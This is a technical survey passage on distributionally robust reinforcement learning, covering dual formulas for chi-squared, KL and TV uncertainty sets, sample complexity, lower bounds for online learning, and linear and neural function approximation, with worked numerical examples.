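The measures also differ in how they treat outcomes that never occur under P₀. If an action always leads to the state worth 10, a χ² or KL adversary cannot change the transition, because putting any probability on a new state makes the distance infinite. A TV adversary with radius 0.06 can still send the agent to the bad state 6 per cent of the time, lowering the mean to 9.4. Whether an agent can learn from live interaction depends on this difference.

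### From a search over distributions to a search over one number

Searching directly for the worst P means choosing a probability for every possible next state. Duality replaces this with a search over one or two numbers. Write P(s′) = y(s′) P₀(s′), so that y is the factor by which the adversary scales each probability, and write the distance as E[f(y)], where E is the average under P₀. For χ², f(y) = (y − 1)², and for KL, f(y) = y log y. Now attach a price λ ≥ 0 to the radius and a price η to the requirement that probabilities sum to one. The adversary minimises

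E[y v] + λ (E[f(y)] − ρ) + η (1 − E[y]).

With the prices fixed, each next state has its own separate minimisation over one number y(s′), which one can solve by hand. What remains is to choose the prices that make the result as large as possible:

worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η − λρ − λ E[f*((η − v)/λ)] },

where f*(x) is the largest value of xy − f(y) over y ≥ 0. For KL, the best η has a formula, and only λ is left:

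worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E[exp(−v/λ)] − λρ }.

For χ², *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) eliminates λ instead, which gives

worst case = max over η of { η − √(1 + ρ) · √E[(η − v)₊²] },

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example with ρ = 0.04, the best η is 24. The average of (24 − v)² is 0.9 × 14² + 0.1 × 24² = 234, and 24 − √(1.04 × 234) = 24 − 15.6 = 8.4, as before.

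When the radius is small enough that no probability reaches zero, the χ² formula simplifies to the mean minus √ρ times the standard deviation. Here that is 9 − 0.2 × 3 = 8.4, and the simplified formula is valid up to ρ = 9, where the adversary has moved all the probability to the bad state.

The TV version is

worst case = max over η of { η − E[(η − v)₊] − ρ (η − min v)₊ },

and with ρ = 0.06 the maximum is at η = 10, which again gives 8.4. Apart from min v, every quantity in these formulas is an average under the nominal model, which is the one the agent can sample. The exception, min v, is the lowest value of any state, including states that the nominal model never reaches.

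A tabular method needs one η or λ for each state-action pair. In larger problems, the agent has to approximate these values too. In their work on function approximation, Ghosh and colleagues learn them as a function of state and action.

### Why single samples lose the robustness

Putting a single observed next state into the χ² formula, as Q-learning does in the ordinary update, gives max over η of { η − √(1 + ρ)(η − v(s′))₊ }. The maximum is v(s′), reached at η = v(s′), because a single sample has no spread for the adversary to exploit. In the example, the update receives 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, so the agent learns the ordinary value of 9 even though it specified a radius of 0.04. Liang and colleagues show that the robust update reduces to the ordinary one in the same way for a family of distance measures that includes χ² and KL.

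Averaging over more visits doesn't help, because the averaging happens after the spread has been lost. Larger batches reduce the error. The formula gives 8.82 on average with batches of two samples, about 8.55 with batches of ten, and about 8.41 with batches of a hundred. On average, the error makes the worst case look better than it is, so a defender underestimates the risk. This happens because the worst case is a convex function of the nominal probabilities in all three dual forms, so by Jensen's inequality its average over noisy estimates is at least its true value.

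### Repairing the update

The most direct fix is to estimate the whole transition table first and then plan with it, so that the formula uses many samples at once. This approach, called model-based learning, needs memory for every transition, which much of the work on robust Q-learning has tried to avoid.

Multilevel Monte Carlo, which Liu and coauthors introduced to robust Q-learning in 2022, removes the bias by using batches of random size. The algorithm draws a level N at random and collects 2^(N+1) next states for one state-action pair. It computes the worst case on the whole batch, subtracts the average of the worst cases on its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing that level. Adding the result to a one-sample estimate gives the right answer on average. In the example, going from one sample to two changes the expected estimate by −0.18, and all further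 doublings together change it by −0.42. Because the division compensates for how rarely the algorithm draws each level, the average correction is the missing −0.6.

Rare large batches can make the expected batch size infinite. Each level doubles the batch, so this happens unless the probability more than halves from one level to the next. The expected batch size was infinite in the original method, and *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) reduced it to a constant. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) caps the level, and *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) does the same for agents that maximise average reward per step. All these methods need a simulator that can return to the same state and action as often as the algorithm requires.

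Liang and colleagues' algorithm learns from one sample at a time, taken from a single continuing run. It stores three extra numbers for each state-action pair: the current η, a running average Z₁ of (η − v(s′))₊², and a running average Z₂ of (η − v(s′))₊. After each sample, it updates both averages, moves η in proportion to 1 − √(1 + ρ) Z₂/√Z₁, and moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ[η − √(1 + ρ) √Z₁]. In the example, at η = 24, the averages settle at Z₁ = 234 and Z₂ = 15, so the correction to η is zero and the term in square brackets equals 8.4.

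The three updates have to run at different speeds, with the averages fastest, η slower and Q slowest, so that each quantity has nearly settled before the next one changes much. Liang and colleagues prove that the table converges to the robust values, but they don't prove how fast. On a small grid beside a cliff, with wind that pushed the agent in a random direction half the time, their method converged about as quickly as a model-based one and much faster than the 2022 multilevel method. Policies trained with larger radii took longer routes away from the water and performed better in stronger wind. The robust policies also beat ordinary Q-learning in the training wind. No policy can beat an optimal one scored on the same criterion, so presumably the baseline had not fully converged, or the test measured return differently from the training objective. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory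 Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) has since proved an error bound for learning from a single run with χ² sets.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, avoid the inner optimisation altogether. For a small KL radius, the worst case is approximately

mean − √(2ρ) × standard deviation,

with an error proportional to ρ. The agent needs only running averages of v(s′) and v(s′)², both of which a single sample estimates without bias. In the example these tend to 9 and 90, so the standard deviation is √(90 − 81) = 3. With ρ = 0.017, the approximation gives about 8.45 where the exact answer is about 8.40. It errs on the optimistic side here, so the learned value is not a certificate.

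Their main theorem is that after n rounds the error is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation that shrinks as 1/√n. This is the usual rate for averaging independent samples, and earlier one-sample methods had a slower proved rate or no proved rate. The theorem also gives the covariance of the errors, which could in principle be used to compute confidence intervals for the robust values. The theorem requires every state to have a unique best action. On an inventory problem with 16 stock levels and 6 order sizes, the fitted rate was n^(−0.49), and a theoretical 95 per cent region contained 92.8 per cent of 1,000 runs.

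Two conditions limit this result. "One sample" means one for every state-action pair in every round, or 96 per round in the inventory problem, so the method still needs a simulator. The proof also requires γ(1 + √(2ρ)) < 1. With γ = 0.9, ρ must be less than about 0.006, a third of the radius in the example. This condition looks stricter than necessary, because the inventory test behaved as predicted with γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, which slightly violate it. But nobody has proved how far the condition can be violated before the method becomes unsafe. In addition, more data never removes the approximation error.

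### What each kind of data access costs

With a simulator that can start from any state, the standard method is to draw the same number of next states for every state-action pair, replace P₀ with the observed frequencies, keep ρ unchanged, and run robust value iteration. For an ordinary MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, getting within ε of the optimum takes on the order of SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that whether robustness raises this number depends on the uncertainty set.

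With TV sets, the number of samples required is SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) times the smaller of 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ρ, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. This is never more than an ordinary MDP requires, and with γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.4 it is a quarter as much. Fewer samples can suffice because, in any state, a TV adversary can move a share ρ of the transition probability to the worst state, which pulls all values towards the lowest one. The values of the best and worst states therefore differ by at most 1/ρ, and values with a smaller range are easier to estimate.

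With χ² uncertainty sets, learning a robust policy can take many more samples than ordinary learning. At a radius ρ around 1, it takes on the order of SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, which is ten times the ordinary number when γ = 0.9. The agent has to estimate rare events accurately because a χ² adversary can make them much more likely. With ρ = 1, for example, it can raise an event's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.01.

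The KL case took longest to analyse, and early bounds on the number of samples contained the factor e^(1/(1−γ)), about 22,000 for γ = 0.9. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far, which depend on p, the smallest positive transition probability. If ρ is below both p and (1 − γ)², robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to constants and logarithms. If ρ is at least log(1/p), it needs only about SA/p samples, whatever the accuracy, because the adversary can force any possible transition and the agent only has to learn which transitions are possible. In the running example, this threshold is log 10, about 2.3. Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds still differ in places.

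A learner with a fixed dataset can't choose where to sample, so the number of samples it needs also depends on a coverage coefficient C, which measures how well the data cover the states that a good policy would visit under the models in the uncertainty set. If the data contain none of the relevant transitions, C is infinite, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't help.

Live interaction lets the agent choose its actions but not its states. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares all three kinds of access for total variation (TV) uncertainty sets. In the table, H is the horizon, or 1/(1 − γ) for the simulator.

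| Access to data | Data needed for error ε | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | min{H, 1/ρ} H²SA / ε² | the agent can query every state and action |
| Fixed dataset | C H⁴S²A / ε² | C is finite |
| Live interaction | no finite amount is always enough | none |
| Live interaction | min{H, 1/ρ} H²SA / ε² | the lowest robust value is zero |

The simulator row counts single transitions and the live rows count whole episodes, so only the way they grow is comparable.

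### When the worst model visits states the data never reach

Lu and colleagues prove the negative result in the third row with two states and two actions. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. Each episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps.

Under the nominal model, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The environment has two versions, which differ only in which action is better. The uncertainty set is a TV ball of radius ρ, where ρ is at most q.

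An agent that interacts with either version never leaves the good state, so it collects the same data in both, no matter how it explores or for how long.

The adversary, however, can move probability ρ from the good state to the bad one, and does so because the bad state has a lower value. The worst-case return therefore depends on what the policy would do in a state the agent has never seen. Choosing the worse action there lowers the worst-case return by ρ(p − q), because the agent reaches the bad state with probability ρ after the first step and the worse action reduces its chance of recovery by p − q.

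Whatever the agent plans to do in the bad state, its losses in the two versions add up to ρ(p − q), so in one of them it loses at least half of that. With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the loss is at least 0.02 per episode, or 20,000 over a million episodes. Robust regret is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best possible worst-case return and the worst-case return of the policy in use, so here it grows linearly in the number of episodes K. Lu and colleagues extend the construction to a longer horizon and obtain a lower bound proportional to ρHK.

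None of this shows up in training, where the agent collects the maximum reward of 3 every time. With a simulator, a few dozen trials of each action from the bad state would almost certainly reveal the better one.

The example also works if the bad state is reachable but very unlikely. If the good state led to it with probability 2^(−H), the agent would need a number of episodes exponential in H to see it. An earlier paper claimed regret of order √K for TV sets when every transition has positive probability under the nominal model, but Lu and colleagues point out an error in its proof.

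### Assumptions that make live learning possible

One solution is to assume that some state has a robust value of zero, which Lu and colleagues call vanishing minimal value. This holds in environments with fail-states, which give no reward and which the agent can't leave, such as a wrecked drone. The TV adversary then does best by moving its share of the probability to a zero-value state, where no decision matters. Under the worst-case model, no transition to a state outside the fail-states is more likely than under the nominal model, so the agent can learn about the states that matter.

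Under this assumption, their algorithm, OPROVI-TV, has regret of order √(min{H, 1/ρ} H²SAK), so its average regret per episode tends to zero as the number of episodes K grows. It estimates transitions from counts, adds a bonus to the robust value of rarely tried actions, and follows the policy with the highest estimated value, including the bonus.

The assumption is reasonable when the worst outcome is final. It excludes cases like the two-state example, where the worst outcome is bad but the policy can and should recover from it. Another such case is a car that never skids in training but could be steered out of a skid. Adding an artificial fail-state to the model doesn't solve the problem, because a TV adversary would start sending the agent there.

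He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure the difficulty instead of ruling it out. They define the supremal visitation ratio as the probability of visiting a state under the worst model divided by the probability under the nominal model, maximised over all states, policies and time steps. In the two-state example it is infinite. For all three kinds of set, their algorithm's regret grows as the square root of the product of this ratio and K, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on that dependence. The KL bound also requires a positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. An agent can't check the ratio before learning because it depends on the nominal model, and the states that would make it large are the ones missing from the data.

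In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh and colleagues aim to remove both assumptions for χ² and KL sets, arguing that these adversaries can't use transitions of zero probability. Their stated regret for χ² is of order √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK). For KL, it contains the factor e^(H²), which is already about 7 × 10¹⁰ for a horizon of 5.

However, the χ² bound can't hold for every environment. One counterexample is a chain of states in which each of h steps leads onward with probability 1/4, and otherwise to a safe state that gives a reward of 1 per step from then on. At the end of the chain, one of two actions earns a final reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and the agent doesn't know which. A χ² radius of 3 lets the adversary raise the onward probability from 1/4 to 1, so in the worst case the agent always reaches the end. In training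 it gets there about once in 4^h episodes. Until then it can only guess, and it loses at least half a point per episode in one of the two possible environments. A regret bound that is polynomial in H and grows as √K would bring the average loss close to zero after polynomially many episodes, but here that takes about 4^h episodes. Such a bound therefore needs more than the training and worst-case environments having the same possible transitions. The ratio from He and colleagues is 4^h in this chain, which correctly indicates that the chain is very hard to learn.

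### Two radii

A learned robust policy has to allow for two problems with its model. The estimated model may differ from the true nominal model because the sample is finite, and an attacker may change the true model. A designer can describe each problem with a ball around a distribution, and papers use similar notation for both, but more data shrinks only the ball for estimation error.

Suppose the agent has tried the action in the running example 100 times and reached the bad state 10 times. The 95 per cent margin on that frequency is about 0.06, which happens to equal the attacker's TV radius. To cover both, the designer needs a TV radius of 0.12, which gives a guaranteed mean of 7.8. After 10,000 trials with the same frequency, the margin is about 0.006, the combined radius is 0.066 and the guarantee is 8.34. More data at this frequency can't raise the guarantee above 8.4. A designer who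 used only the margin from the 10,000 trials would report 8.94, and an attacker with a radius of 0.06 could push the mean well below that. Adding the radii works for TV because TV obeys the triangle inequality. The χ² and KL distances don't, so they need a separate analysis of the estimation error.

The sample-size theorems treat the attacker's changes to the transition model separately from estimation error. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021), the radius of the χ² set stays fixed while the error in the estimated worst case shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. Online learners such as OPROVI-TV and He and colleagues' algorithm are pessimistic about the attacker but optimistic about estimation error, because the bonus for rarely tried actions makes the agent explore. A cautious learner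 with a fixed dataset cannot explore and is pessimistic about both.

Some methods described as robust deal only with estimation error. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) makes the agent more cautious early in learning and less so as data accumulate. That is sensible if the environment stays the same after training, but it offers no protection against an attacker who arrives later. The designer can't estimate the attacker's radius from samples of the nominal model, and has to choose it from knowledge of what the attacker can do.

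## Why approximate values break robust updates, and how linear models restore them

The methods so far store a separate value for every state or state-action pair. A linear model describes each state s by a list of d features φ(s) and computes its value as a weighted sum φ(s)·w, so the agent has only d weights to learn. A Bellman update usually produces targets that no choice of weights can match exactly. The agent therefore projects the targets onto the features, which means it picks the weights that fit the targets best by least squares, counting each state in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

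Projection causes two problems for robust learning. Repeated updates may diverge, and features that represent the ordinary values perfectly may be unable to represent the robust ones.

### Divergence under projection

The robust Bellman operator shrinks the largest error over all states by a factor of γ. Projection never increases the root-mean-square error weighted by the data, but it can increase the largest error, because states that are rare in the data have little weight in the fit. This is harmless in ordinary learning if the data come from the policy being evaluated, because the update then shrinks the weighted error too. In robust learning, the weights come from the nominal model but the adversary chooses the next states, so the update may not shrink the weighted error.

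A two-state example shows the problem. A single feature with weight w equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the estimated values are w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and w = 0 represents them exactly. From either state, the nominal model sends the agent to the second state with probability 0.1. A TV adversary with ρ = 0.3 can raise this probability to 0.4, and does so whenever w is negative.

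With γ = 0.9 and w = −1, the robust update gives both states the target 0.9 × (0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−2)) = −1.26, which reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.26. But the best fit to these targets is w = −1.07, which gives the second state a value of −2.13, so the largest error ends up higher than it started. Each round multiplies w by 1.066, and after 100 rounds w is about −600. Without the adversary, the factor is 0.84 and the estimate converges to zero. The example has no sampling error, so more data would not help.

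### Limiting how far the adversary can move

Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, found a condition that prevents this. Let P̂ be the model that generates the data and π̂ the policy that collects them. For a fixed policy π, the projected robust update converges if some β < 1 satisfies

γ P(s′ | s, π(s)) ≤ β P̂(s′ | s, π̂(s)) for all states s and s′ and every P in the uncertainty set.

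The proof compares two value estimates. At any state, their robust updates differ by at most γ times the average gap between the estimates under some model in the set. The condition bounds this by β times the average gap under P̂, and averaging under P̂ does not increase the weighted gap. The robust update therefore shrinks the weighted gap to at most β times its original size, and projection does not increase it.

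Dividing both sides by γ shows that every transition probability must be less than 1/γ times its sampling value. With γ = 0.9, the adversary can raise a probability by at most 11 per cent, and with γ = 0.99 by about 1 per cent, so a chance of 0.1 can rise only to 0.101. For an action with two outcomes, this corresponds to a χ² radius of about 0.00001, compared with 0.04 in the earlier example. Rarer transitions require an even smaller radius. The same 1 per cent must also cover any difference between π and π̂.

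The accuracy guarantee weakens well before the limit. Tamar and colleagues bound the final weighted error by 1/(1 − β) times the smallest error the features allow. At γ = 0.99, even allowing an adversary to raise probabilities by half a per cent requires β = 0.995, which makes this multiplier about 200.

The condition does not apply to transitions into terminal states, whose value is known to be zero, so it does not restrict an attacker who only ends the episode. It is also unnecessary for models that only average values, such as non-overlapping grid tiles or nearest neighbours, because these never increase the largest error. Otherwise, the iteration may diverge even if the condition fails at only one state and that state has its own exact value, according to *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013), an earlier version of the work.

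Divergence is possible but not inevitable. Tamar and colleagues tested their method on option trading, with γ = 0.98 and an uncertainty set that severely violated the condition, and had no convergence problems. The robust trader ended with low payoffs less often than the ordinary one, but also with high payoffs less often. When the true price process differed in form from the model, the robust trader did better throughout. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) also needs an assumption about the discount factor to ensure that the projected robust update contracts.

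### When the features cannot hold the robust values

Take the earlier action that leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and let the chance p of the bad state vary between states and be one of the features. The ordinary value, 10 − 10p, is linear in p. Under a χ² set with ρ = 0.04, the worst case is again the mean minus 0.2 times the standard deviation:

10(1 − p) − 2√(p(1 − p)).

This equals 8.4 at p = 0.1, 4 at p = 0.5 and 0.4 at p = 0.9. The line through the first and last points equals 4.4 at p = 0.5, so no linear function of p fits all three. A TV adversary with ρ = 0.06 gives 10(0.94 − p) up to p = 0.94 and zero beyond it, which is piecewise linear with a kink at p = 0.94.

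The worst-case step is nonlinear, so it can turn a function that the model can represent into one that it can't. Ghosh and colleagues note that common function classes are not closed under robust Bellman operators, and that robust values may lack a low-dimensional approximation even where the ordinary values have one. Their method measures difficulty by the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which the next section covers.

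### Freezing the target

*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, by Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, keeps general linear features and gives an error bound for every discount factor below 1. The agent learns in blocks. In each one, it freezes its current Q-function, estimates the robust targets that follow from it, and fits new weights to those targets. It also clips all values to the range the rewards permit.

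To estimate the targets from single transitions, the agent has to deal with the square root in the χ² formula. Mandal and colleagues use the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of { z/(2u) + u/2 }.

For a fixed u, the right-hand side is linear in z, so one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of it. The agent learns u and the dual variable η as functions of features too. It keeps u above a small floor, which adds a small known bias.

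Their bound on the largest error has two parts. The first is the starting error, which shrinks by a factor of γ with each block. The second is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of the sampling error, the floor bias and several approximation errors. One of these, the closure error, measures how far the projected update can be from the exact one for any Q-function in the class. Mandal and colleagues point out that it can be positive even if the features represent the optimal robust values perfectly.

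In the two-state example, a χ² radius of 1 also lets the adversary raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.4. If rewards could be as large as 1, the agent would clip values between −10 and 10. Clipping stops the divergence, but the estimates settle at −5.6 and −10 when both should be zero. Freezing the target therefore makes the bound valid for every γ, but the answer can still be inaccurate for some sets of features.

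The data come from one continuing run of a fixed behaviour policy. The run must visit every state-action pair, and the influence of its starting point must decay geometrically. If the function classes are rich enough for a target error ε, a run length of order ε⁻⁶ is enough, so halving the target error multiplies the bound on the data by 64.

Neither experiment tests the linear theory with real approximation. The first, a small cliff grid, gives each state-action pair its own feature, so it is tabular. After 6 million transitions, when moves failed more often than in training, the robust policy stayed closer to the optimal robust policy than ordinary Q-learning did. Near the training failure rate, it did worse than Q-learning. The second experiment uses neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, to train a controller to swing up a pendulum whose motor reverses 10 per cent of non-zero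 commands. At a reversal rate of 25 per cent, the edge of the uncertainty set, one robust version scored 129 points more than its non-robust counterpart, with a 95 per cent interval of 95 to 164.

### Linear models with uncertain factors

The closure error disappears if the environment itself has the right structure. In a linear MDP, a known feature list φ(s, a) describes each state-action pair, and

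P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′), r(s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) θᵢ.

The features are non-negative and sum to one. Each μᵢ is an unknown probability distribution over next states, called a factor distribution, so every transition mixes the same d distributions in different proportions. The factors and the reward weights θᵢ may change between time steps.

A d-rectangular uncertainty set puts a ball of radius ρ around each factor distribution and lets the adversary choose within each ball independently. The features stay fixed. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, use TV balls. For any next-step value function V, the worst case is then

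min Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) E_μᵢ[V] = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) min E_μᵢ[V].

The minimum can move inside the sum because the φᵢ are non-negative and the adversary picks each μᵢ separately. Each minimum on the right is a single number, wᵢ, that does not depend on s or a. The robust Q-value is therefore φ(s, a)·(θ + w), which is linear in the features for any V.

In the example with p, the features are 1 − p and p. Without the adversary, the first factor always leads to the good state and the second always leads to the bad state. With ρ = 0.06, the adversary can make the first factor miss the good state 6 per cent of the time, but it cannot make the second any worse. So w = (9.4, 0), and the robust value is 9.4(1 − p), which is a straight line in p.

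If every state-action pair has its own feature, d-rectangularity is the same as (s, a)-rectangularity. The approach saves work only when d is much smaller than the number of pairs, which rules out some simple environments. For example, if the 100-cell grid robot's moves never fail, each move leads to one cell with certainty. A mixture of distributions can put all its probability on one cell only if every distribution in the mixture does, so the model needs a separate factor for each cell the robot can enter. This makes d at least 100, the number of states.

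### The learning algorithm and its bonus

Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first provably efficient algorithm for learning such a model through live interaction, DR-LSVI-UCB. After each episode it works backwards from the last step. For a threshold η, it caps the estimated next-step values at η and regresses them on the features of all past transitions at that step:

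z(η) = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ(s, a) min{V(s′), η}, with Λ = Σ φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ + λI.

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ > 0 is a small constant that keeps Λ invertible. The entry zᵢ(η) estimates the average capped value under factor i. The TV dual then gives

wᵢ = max over η of { zᵢ(η) − ρη }.

This version of the dual has no term for the lowest value of any state, because the algorithm assumes a fail-state with value zero. The same assumption made live learning possible in the previous section.

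Finally, the algorithm adds an exploration bonus to φ(s, a)·(θ + w):

c Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) √((Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ),

where c is a constant set by the theory. The bonus is large when a pair depends on factors that the data have rarely involved. With one feature per pair, n past visits and λ = 1, it becomes c/√(n + 1), the familiar bonus for rarely tried actions. The robust version sums over factors because each wᵢ comes from its own maximisation and has its own error.

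Over K episodes of H steps, the average gap between the best possible worst-case return and that of the policies used is of order d²H²/√K, ignoring logarithms, and does not depend on the number of states. The comparable rate for an ordinary linear MDP is d^(3/2)H²/√K, so this analysis gives a gap larger by a factor of √d in the robust case. Liu and Xu left open whether this difference is necessary. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later gave both upper and lower bounds, based on regressions that weight each sample by its variance.

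### Staying close to a reference policy

DR-LSVI-UCB has to find the action with the highest Q-value, which is hard when actions are continuous or very numerous. Gu and colleagues' algorithm, DR-RPO, instead charges the policy τ times its KL distance from a reference policy π_ref. The best policy then has a closed form:

π(a | s) is proportional to π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

A designer can use an existing safe controller as the reference policy and let the robust values adjust it. The rest of the algorithm, including the regression and the bonus, stays the same. The guarantee applies to the worst-case return after subtracting the penalty for deviating from the reference. This penalty is small in the reported tests, at most 0.028 per step with 16 actions, a uniform reference and τ = 0.01.

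Gu and colleagues also state a rate of d²H²/√K, but the bound in their theorem has an additional factor of 1/κ, where κ measures how thoroughly every policy explores every combination of features at every step. Since κ is at most about 1/d, the printed bound is no better than d³H²/√K. Requiring every policy to explore this way is demanding, and their own five-state test environment does not meet this requirement. Every episode starts in the same state, where two of the four features are zero, so κ = 0. A weaker form of the theorem, which bounds the gap by the average bonus along the agent's path, does not need the assumption about exploration.

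In that environment an episode has three steps. The first action sets the chance, between 0 and 0.6, of jumping straight to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step; otherwise the agent takes a slower route. In the test environment, a jump at the first step ends in the fail-state with probability q. The listed parameters give a training return of about 1.78 for the policy that jumps as often as possible and 1.44 for the cautious policy, which avoids the first jump. The cautious policy is better in the test environment once q exceeds 0.28, and at q = 1 its return is 1.44, compared with 0.58 for the other policy.

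After 100 training episodes, DR-RPO withstood the change better than three non-robust methods, especially at high q, and matched or slightly outperformed DR-LSVI-UCB. The theory does not explain this success, because with d = 4, H = 3 and K = 100, even the more favourable rate gives 14.4, far more than any policy can earn in three steps.

The reported advantage probably depends on telling the agent which factor will change. If the uncertainty set gives every factor the same radius, as in the paper's definition, the exact robust policy still jumps, because the slow route could also lead to the fail-state. If the radius applies only to the first-step jump, the agent switches to the slow route once ρ exceeds 0.28.

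A second test uses an option whose price rises or falls by 2 per cent at each of ten steps. The agent trains with equal odds of a rise or a fall, and is tested with the probability of a rise set between 0.15 and 0.85. DR-RPO was more robust than the ordinary value-based method, and as robust as DR-LSVI-UCB under large shifts. No finite set of factors can describe this environment exactly, because the price is continuous and each price has only two successors. The result is therefore evidence that DR-RPO can work when its assumptions do not hold.

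### Do attackers act through features?

The mathematics depends on the d-rectangular set, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. Suppose an attacker in the example with p can move 6 per cent of the probability at any single state-action pair. Where p = 0.9, this attacker cuts the chance of reaching the good state from 0.1 to 0.04 and the value from 1 to 0.4. The d-rectangular model with the same radius puts the worst case at 0.94, so its guarantee does not hold against this attacker. The model would need a factor radius of 0.6 to cover the attack. But that radius applies wherever the factor appears, and where p = 0.1 it lowers the guaranteed value from 8.46 to 3.6, although the attacker can only reduce the value to 8.4.

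Gu and colleagues adopt the structure to handle large state and action spaces, and they credit such assumptions with the recent progress in online robust learning. Results on more general uncertainty sets partly support this choice. Without rectangularity, evaluating even one policy can be NP-hard, and according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), there is no contracting Bellman operator. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that any uncertainty set compatible with dynamic programming has an equivalent s-rectangular or (s, a)-rectangular set.

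These results show that a designer needs some form of independence, but they don't show that independence between features is better than other forms. Sharing factors also doesn't capture attacks that are linked across states. The worst choice of μᵢ is the same for every state and action, so the robust values don't change if the adversary can choose the factors separately for each state-action pair.

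Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, drop the feature-wise set. They require only the nominal model to be linear and let the adversary choose any transition within a TV ball, linear or not. This works because, for a fixed threshold η, the average of min{V(s′), η} under the nominal model is still linear in the features. An agent can estimate that average by regression and then maximise over η separately for each state-action pair. The resulting Q-values aren't linear, but the agent can compute them from linear estimates.

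Their results are for games with several agents, each with its own d features. With a simulator, the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with error ε from about H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. With live interaction, regret over K episodes is of order dAH²√K, where A is the largest number of actions available to any one agent. The live version collects data under approximations of the worst-case model as well as in the nominal environment, so something has to play the adversary during training.

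## Robust value learning and planning with neural networks

Linear models make robust values learnable by restricting the environment or the adversary. Neural networks can represent many more functions, but a robust learner still has to solve the inner minimisation at every state-action pair, and it can't store a separate dual variable for each one. The usual solution is to train a second function that predicts the dual variable from the state and action. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee and Tsukamoto, 2026) doesn't face this problem because it uses a table, and a language model only supplies the starting values.

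### One regression in place of many searches

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, developed this idea for an agent that has only a fixed dataset. They use total variation (TV) sets and assume a fail-state with value zero, so the worst case at one state-action pair is

max over η of { (1 − ρ)η − E[(η − v(s′))₊] }.

Replacing the number η with a function g(s, a), reversing the sign and averaging over the data gives the dual loss:

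L(g) = E[ (g(s, a) − v(s′))₊ − (1 − ρ) g(s, a) ].

Minimising L over all functions g gives the same result as solving each pair's problem separately and then averaging, because the value of g at one pair does not affect the terms for other pairs. In the earlier example, an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0, and ρ is 0.06. That pair contributes −0.84g to the loss for g up to 10, and 0.06g − 9 beyond that. The minimum is −8.4 at g = 10, which is the negative of the worst-case value, 8.4.

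For a fixed g, the loss is an average over observed transitions, so one next state per state-action pair gives an unbiased estimate. A network with limited capacity may not reach the minimum everywhere. These errors make the estimated worst case too low, because the true worst case is a maximum over η and any other choice of η gives a lower value.

Overfitting causes the opposite error. In a continuous environment the data rarely contain the same state-action pair twice, so a flexible network could memorise each observed outcome by setting g(s, a) = v(s′). Suppose an action leads to states worth 10 and 1 with equal probability, and ρ = 0.3. The adversary does best by moving 0.3 of the probability from the better state to the fail-state, which leaves a mean of 2.5. A network that had memorised the outcomes would give 0.7 × 5.5 = 3.85. The dual function therefore has to generalise across similar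 pairs, just as the value function does.

### Robust fitted Q-iteration

The algorithm of Panaganti and colleagues, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), starts from Q = 0 and alternates between two regressions on the same dataset. It fits g to the current Q by minimising the dual loss, and then fits a new Q by least squares to the targets

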